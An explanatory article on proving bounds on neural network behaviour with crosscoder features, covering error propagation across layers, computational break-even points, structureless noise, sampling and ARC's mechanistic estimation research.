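Gross told Filan that bounding the overlaps without checking every pair of directions would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless one picks the directions systematically instead of at random. He proposed picking them systematically to handle interference from features that matter elsewhere in the network, which one can't simply remove. He was also advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress noise that serves no purpose.

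A classical construction of systematic directions uses a grid with 47 columns and 47 rows, whose 2,209 cells serve as the dimensions, slightly fewer than a layer of Gemma 2 2B has. Each polynomial $P(x)=\alpha+\beta x+\gamma x^2$ with coefficients from 0 to 46 picks out one cell in each column $x$, the one in row $P(x)$ modulo 47. The direction for $P$ has the entry $1/\sqrt{47}$ in those cells and 0 elsewhere. Because 47 is prime, two different polynomials agree in at most two columns, so no two directions overlap by more than $2/47$, or about 0.043.

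The rule gives 103,823 directions of length 1. A checker only has to confirm that their 229 million entries follow the rule, whereas checking every overlap would take 5.4 billion inner products. The same number of random directions in the same dimension would have a largest overlap of about 0.14. If feature strengths are between 0 and 1, the directions that follow the rule keep the interference below one half for up to 11 active features.

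A trained network doesn't come with such directions, and replacing its own could damage it. One small experiment suggests the damage can be modest. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) trained a network to compute more ReLU functions than it has hidden neurons. The loss used the fourth power of the errors, which penalizes large errors more heavily than the usual square. Replacing the trained codes with hand-designed binary ones raised the loss by only 10% to 20%. This is an average loss on a toy task, so it doesn't show that a language model would tolerate the same replacement.

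### What language models lack

In all of these small networks, people knew the right answers exactly and could describe the possible inputs with a formula. The parts that a proof treats alike, such as the neurons of a circuit, also do nearly identical work. In language, no formula gives the correct next word, and nobody knows a transformation that would swap a latent for commas with one for casinos and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

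Finding the structure also took people a lot of work. Yip and colleagues call their method highly labour-intensive and say it needs automated tools before it can be practical. Gross was drawn to crosscoders because training them produces most of the ingredients of a proof automatically, but the resulting latents have no known symmetry, and their overlaps follow no rule.

Approximate symmetry within small families of latents might still help. For example, the latents for the seven days of the week may have similar effects on later layers. A proof could bound the effect of an average day once and put the differences between days into an error term, much as the mean+diff trick did for tokens. This would reduce seven cases to one wherever the differences are small compared with the margin between the model's best answer and the next.

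## Assembling the whole proof and judging it

Each proof about a small network needed its own argument, but *Interactions between crosscoder features* describes one procedure for every network, once someone has trained a crosscoder on it.

### The steps in order

The procedure bounds the average loss on a fixed dataset:

1. Store the encoded dataset. For every token, the proof lists the active latents and their strengths. In the crosscoder for TinyStories-Instruct-33M, this takes an average of 20 labels and 20 numbers per token.
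2. Compute the loss that the crosscoder predicts. The checker decodes each token's latents at the last layer and applies the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each possible next token.
3. Measure the starting error. The checker decodes the latents at the first layer and computes the distance to the token's real embedding, which it can look up.
4. Carry the error bound through the network, one layer at a time.
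5. Convert the error at the last layer into a limit on the change in loss, and add it to the predicted loss.

For step 4, let $F_l$ be the function that layer $l$ computes, $a^l$ the real activations after it, $u$ the stored latent values and $W^l$ the decoder matrix for that layer. The *Lipschitz constant* $K_l$ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. Suppose that the decoded activations before the layer are within $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ of the real ones. Then

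$$\|a^l - W^l u\| \;\le\; \|F_l(a^{l-1}) - F_l(W^{l-1}u)\| + \|F_l(W^{l-1}u) - W^l u\| \;\le\; K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l .$$

The first term is the old error after the layer has stretched it. The second, $\delta_l$, is the layer's own error: the distance between the layer's output on the decoded activations and the activations the crosscoder decodes afterwards. It consists of the interaction error and each latent's separate mismatch. The right side becomes the new limit $\varepsilon_l$.

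Suppose that a network has four layers with a Lipschitz constant of 2, a starting error of 0.1 and an error of 0.1 at each layer. The bound grows from 0.1 to

$$0.3,\quad 0.7,\quad 1.5,\quad 3.1 .$$

The starting error doubles four times and accounts for 1.6 of the final 3.1. The four layer errors add 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, from first to last, so an error in an early layer adds far more to the bound than an equal error near the end. With twelve such layers, the final bound would be 819.

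If every constant were 1, the errors would add up to 0.5 after four layers and 1.3 after twelve. Constants of 1 are hard to get in a transformer because each block adds its output to its input, so the simplest bound on the block's constant is 1 plus the constant of the part it adds. An attention layer has a finite constant only over a limited range of activations, because it computes its scores by multiplying two activation vectors together.

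The paper's simplified version measures loss as a distance, which makes step 5 a plain addition. A language model's loss needs a conversion. If $z_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $y$ is the correct next token, the loss is

$$\log \sum_j e^{\,z_j - z_y} .$$

If each difference $z_j - z_y$ is wrong by at most $\eta$, the loss is also wrong by at most $\eta$. Ignoring the final normalisation step, $\eta$ is the last layer's error times the largest distance between two tokens' unembedding vectors. If that distance is 1 and the crosscoder predicts a loss of 2, the upper bound on the loss in the four-layer example is 5.1. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8, so the four-layer bound would still be informative, but the twelve-layer bound would not.

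### Total cost and the break-even dataset

For a dataset of $N$ tokens, brute force takes $N$ runs of the network. The crosscoder-based proof takes about $m^2$ runs for the pairs of latents, plus some computation for each token, because the checker has to read and decode the stored latents. Gross told Filan that this per-token part resembles running the dataset through a two-layer model, and he was not sure that the whole proof would take less computation than brute force.

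If the per-token work takes a fraction $c$ of a full run, the proof takes less computation than brute force when $m^2 + cN < N$, or

$$N \;>\; \frac{m^2}{1-c} .$$

The fraction $c$ can be large for a small model. A model with four layers, 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,000 uses about 67 million multiplications per token, 38 million of them in the unembedding. A checker that decodes the last layer and then unembeds the result would therefore save at most 42% of the multiplications, however large the dataset is.

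It can avoid most of this work by unembedding each latent's direction once and storing the scores. Combining 20 stored lists of 50,000 scores each takes a million multiplications, which lowers $c$ to about 1.5%. Preparing the lists for 1,536 latents takes less computation than 1,000 runs of the model.

| Latents | Break-even if per-token work is negligible | Break-even if it takes half a run |
|---|---|---|
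| 1,536 | 2.36 million tokens | 4.7 million tokens |
| 16,384 | 268 million tokens | 537 million tokens |
| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion tokens | 2 trillion tokens |

The smallest dictionary easily reaches the break-even point. At 200 tokens per story, the crosscoder's training data would contain 420 million tokens, and the pair checks would take about 0.6% as much computation as brute force. Gemma Scope trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on 4 billion tokens, which is 15 times the break-even point for a dictionary of that size. But to break even, a dictionary of a million latents would need a dataset comparable in size to those used to train entire language models.

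These figures are optimistic because attention adds work that $m^2$ leaves out. The effect of a pair may depend on how far apart the two latents are in the text, which would require more runs. Computing an attention score from the table of latent pairs takes 400 products when 20 latents are active at each position, whereas the ordinary inner product in GPT-2 small takes 64. On long texts, it would be better for the checker to rebuild the query and key vectors from the latents.

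A larger dictionary reduces the reconstruction error but quickly increases the computation a proof needs. In Leask and colleagues' SAEs, going from 768 to 98,304 latents shortened the typical residual by only about a third, but it would multiply the number of runs in a pairwise proof by 16,384. Gross told Filan that he would like to see the crosscoder's reconstruction error plotted against proof length instead of sparsity. His ideal proof goes over the network's parameters once and the dataset once, so the computation it needs is roughly the sum of the two sizes, whereas brute force needs roughly their product.

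### Why the bounds are vacuous for whole models

So far, the size of the error has been a bigger obstacle than the length of the proof. *Interactions between crosscoder features* predicts no useful bound even for the whole four-layer TinyStories model. It suggests that better ways of splitting up the error could help, though they would probably make the proof longer.

Gross expected bounds for language models to be vacuous unless the number of features is close to the number of data points. A pairwise proof with that many features would take more computation than brute force. It takes less only if $m^2$ is below $N$, so a dataset of 4 billion tokens allows at most about 63,000 latents. A dictionary with 4 billion latents would require $1.6\times10^{19}$ runs. If Gross is right, no dictionary size makes this kind of proof both useful and compact unless the error per latent becomes much smaller.

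The crosscoder's own accuracy is also a problem. Its reconstruction in the last MLP layer scores only 0.13 on average, which suggests that step 2 would already predict the loss poorly. The recursion hardly amplifies errors in that layer, but the checker computes the predicted loss from the activations decoded there, so even a perfect bound on how errors spread would not make up for a poor prediction.

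### Structureless noise

Much of the error comes from parts of the network that seem to do nothing. Gross calls this *structureless noise* and explained it to Filan using the network that finds the largest of several numbers. Its attention scores come from the product of the embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding again. Two directions account for almost everything useful in this product. One represents the size of a token, and the other is common to all the query tokens. The rest looks nearly random. Gross thought that keeping only the size part would even improve the network's performance, but a proof still has to account for the remainder.

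A proof that doesn't multiply the matrices out has to bound the remainder from the sizes of their entries. In the 32-dimensional network, each entry of the product is a sum of $32^3 = 32{,}768$ terms. Suppose every term has size $s$. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and the sum is typically about $\sqrt{32{,}768}\,s \approx 181s$. In the worst case, all the terms have the same sign and add up to $32{,}768\,s$, which is about 181 times the typical value. At a width of 768, the ratio would be about 21,000.

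Better inequalities narrow the gap. For example, we can multiply the lengths of the outer vectors by the largest factor by which each middle matrix stretches any vector. For random matrices of width $n$, this bound is about $4\sqrt{n}$ times the typical value, or 23 times for width 32 and 111 times for width 768. The gap still grows with the width, and each further matrix multiplies it again.

Multiplying out the four matrices would remove this problem, and Gross agreed that the computation is feasible even with a large vocabulary. But this method doesn't work across a nonlinear layer, where the effective product depends on which neurons are on. In a crosscoder-based proof, the noise reappears as many small contributions to each neuron and small errors from thousands of neurons. If 3,072 neurons each produce an error of the same length in unrelated directions, the total error is about 55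 times as long as one neuron's, but a proof that adds up the lengths has to allow for 3,072 times.

Gross compared the task to explaining how a person grows. A proof would have to describe the growth processes and also show that nothing in the body acts like any known poison. Interpretability researchers mostly look for the structure that produces a behaviour and spend little effort showing that nothing else in the network could disrupt it.

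### Clustering, retraining and sampling

One response is to group similar data points, as *Interactions between crosscoder features* suggests. The checker could run the network exactly on one member of each group and bound how far the outputs for the other members can differ from that member's output. The exact run doesn't use the dictionary, so the bound has no layer errors $\delta_l$ and depends only on the initial distance between inputs and how much the layers can increase it. If each of four layers can at most double a distance, an input 0.1 away from the chosen member would give an output at most 1.6 away from that member's output.

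Smaller groups make the proof longer, since groups that average two members save at most half the work. Gross gave the example of merging two texts that differ only in how they capitalise a word. He expected such simple merging to keep the bound useful, but he expected most existing explanations that go further to make it vacuous. Even merging texts by distance may be too ambitious, since the certificates that Zhang and colleagues computed for GPT-2 small would leave only one text in each group. A useful grouping would need a specific argument for why the network treats two different tokens alike.

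A second approach is to fine-tune the network to suppress noise, so that less of it accumulates in a worst-case bound. If Gross is right that the noise slightly harms the small attention network, removing it there would not hurt performance. But the theorem would apply only to the altered network, and a language model might perform worse after fine-tuning. Gross thought this could be acceptable where the stakes are extremely high. He saw no fundamental obstacle to scaling such proofs, though he expected the work to be very difficult. He did not expect proofs much shorter than brute force for models deployed without such fine-tuning.

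Sampling takes far less compute but gives up certainty. By Hoeffding's inequality, running the network on about 69,000 independently drawn inputs bounds its accuracy to within one percentage point, except with a probability of one in a million. This number is about 3% of the $m^2$ runs for the small crosscoder, and it doesn't depend on the size of the network or the dataset. Sampling is therefore a very strong alternative to a feature-based proof that only bounds average accuracy.

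Sampling is much weaker for rare failures. If a network fails on one input in 10 million, 69,000 samples will miss every failure more than 99% of the time. We also can't reweight the sample for a distribution in which those inputs are common, as we can with a proof by cases.

A proof can also use sampling. Filan suggested checking a random selection of the entries in a matrix product and inferring that the rest are small. Gross liked the idea, but pointed out that different paths through a network share matrices, which makes it harder to combine the estimates. Sampling can also miss a few large entries. The attention table for 64 numbers has 4,096 entries, and a sample of 64 entries would miss any particular one 98% of the time. If that entry is large, the network may attend to the wrong token whenever the corresponding pair of numbers occurs.

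### Heuristic estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out a research programme that gives up proof but still analyses the network's weights. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that there is always some "mechanistic" estimate of a network's average behaviour that is at least as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. For trained networks, the estimation method would also receive an explanation of the structure that training has put into the weights.

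According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of its researchers, the word "mechanistic" has no precise definition yet. The guiding rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The account illustrates this with the question of how many numbers below $2^{30}$ have an even number of prime factors. Each such number scores $+1$, and every other number scores $-1$. If the scores of 1,000 checked numbers add up to $-20$, sampling gives an estimated average of $-0.02$ for all the numbers. For a mechanistic estimate, one could presume that the unchecked scores average zero and are unrelated to the checked ones. The estimated average would then be $-20$ divided by $2^{30}$, which is practically zero.

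That presumption may be wrong, in which case the estimate can be very bad. ARC hopes that whenever such a method fails, there is a reason that one could describe and incorporate into the estimate.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) apply this to networks with random weights in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method estimates the average output over random inputs without running the network on any of them. It tracks the mean of every neuron and the covariances between neurons. The more accurate versions also track higher-order *cumulants*, which measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution. The method updates these numbers at each matrix multiplication and approximates the effect of each nonlinear function by a short series.

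This works with noise, and worst-case bounds fail, because two different neurons in a wide random network are usually almost uncorrelated, so their joint effects shrink as the width grows. For a fixed depth and a small enough target error, the method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width. In tests at width 256, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, but the most detailed version did worse than sampling with eight hidden layers.

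The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, the method estimated probabilities near two in a million with an error below 30%. Sampling is useless with that much computation because it would usually find no such event. But the theorem behind the method bounds the average error over random choices of weights, so it guarantees nothing about any one network.

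Trained networks are the main difficulty. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and training to the much harder inductive step. Training can make particular higher-order patterns important, and the method would need advice about which ones to track. The center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. Its researchers studied three of these models in detail, and they fully understand the smallest but not the largest.

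Work on the untrained case has continued. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to other random problems, such as counting the solutions of random logical formulas. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates, starting with random networks of eight hidden layers. In December 2026, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to a stronger conjecture, that mechanistic estimates can always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. The original conjecture, that they can always match sampling, remains open.

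For feature cases, Gross favours proving what one can about the structured part of the network and using sampling or heuristic estimates for the rest. The four-layer recursion shows how much this could reduce the estimated error. If the errors from different layers are independent, their squared lengths add instead of their lengths, and the estimate of the final error falls from 3.1 to about 1.85. If a typical error also grows by a factor of only 1.1 per layer instead of the worst-case 2, the estimate falls to 0.28. Neither assumption follows from the crosscoder, and features that occur together in text are not independent. A result that uses these assumptions is an estimate of the loss, and the true loss may be higher.

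### A checklist for a claimed proof

A reader can test a claim to have proved something by feature cases with these questions:

1. Does the theorem cover a fixed dataset, every sparse combination of latents or every possible input? If any step relies on a sample, the conclusion holds only with some stated probability, and if a step presumes independence, the result isn't a proof. A bound on average loss also leaves open what the network does on a rare input.
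2. What is the maximum number of active latents, as opposed to the mean? The proof should give the share of tokens above its limit and count them at the worst possible score.
3. How does the proof treat the residual? An average reconstruction error is not a limit for every token. If the checker measures the residual only at the first layer, the recursion has to account for it at all the others, including attention and normalisation layers.
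4. What happens to combinations that never occurred in the data? The proof can ignore them only if the theorem concerns a fixed dataset.
5. Do other dictionaries give similar results? The claim should include the number of cases and the bound for several seeds and sizes.
6. Does the proof beat brute force at equal cost? The count should include the pair checks, the per-token work and any further splitting of cases. A proof that takes a tenth of the computation for the full dataset has to establish an accuracy above 10%.
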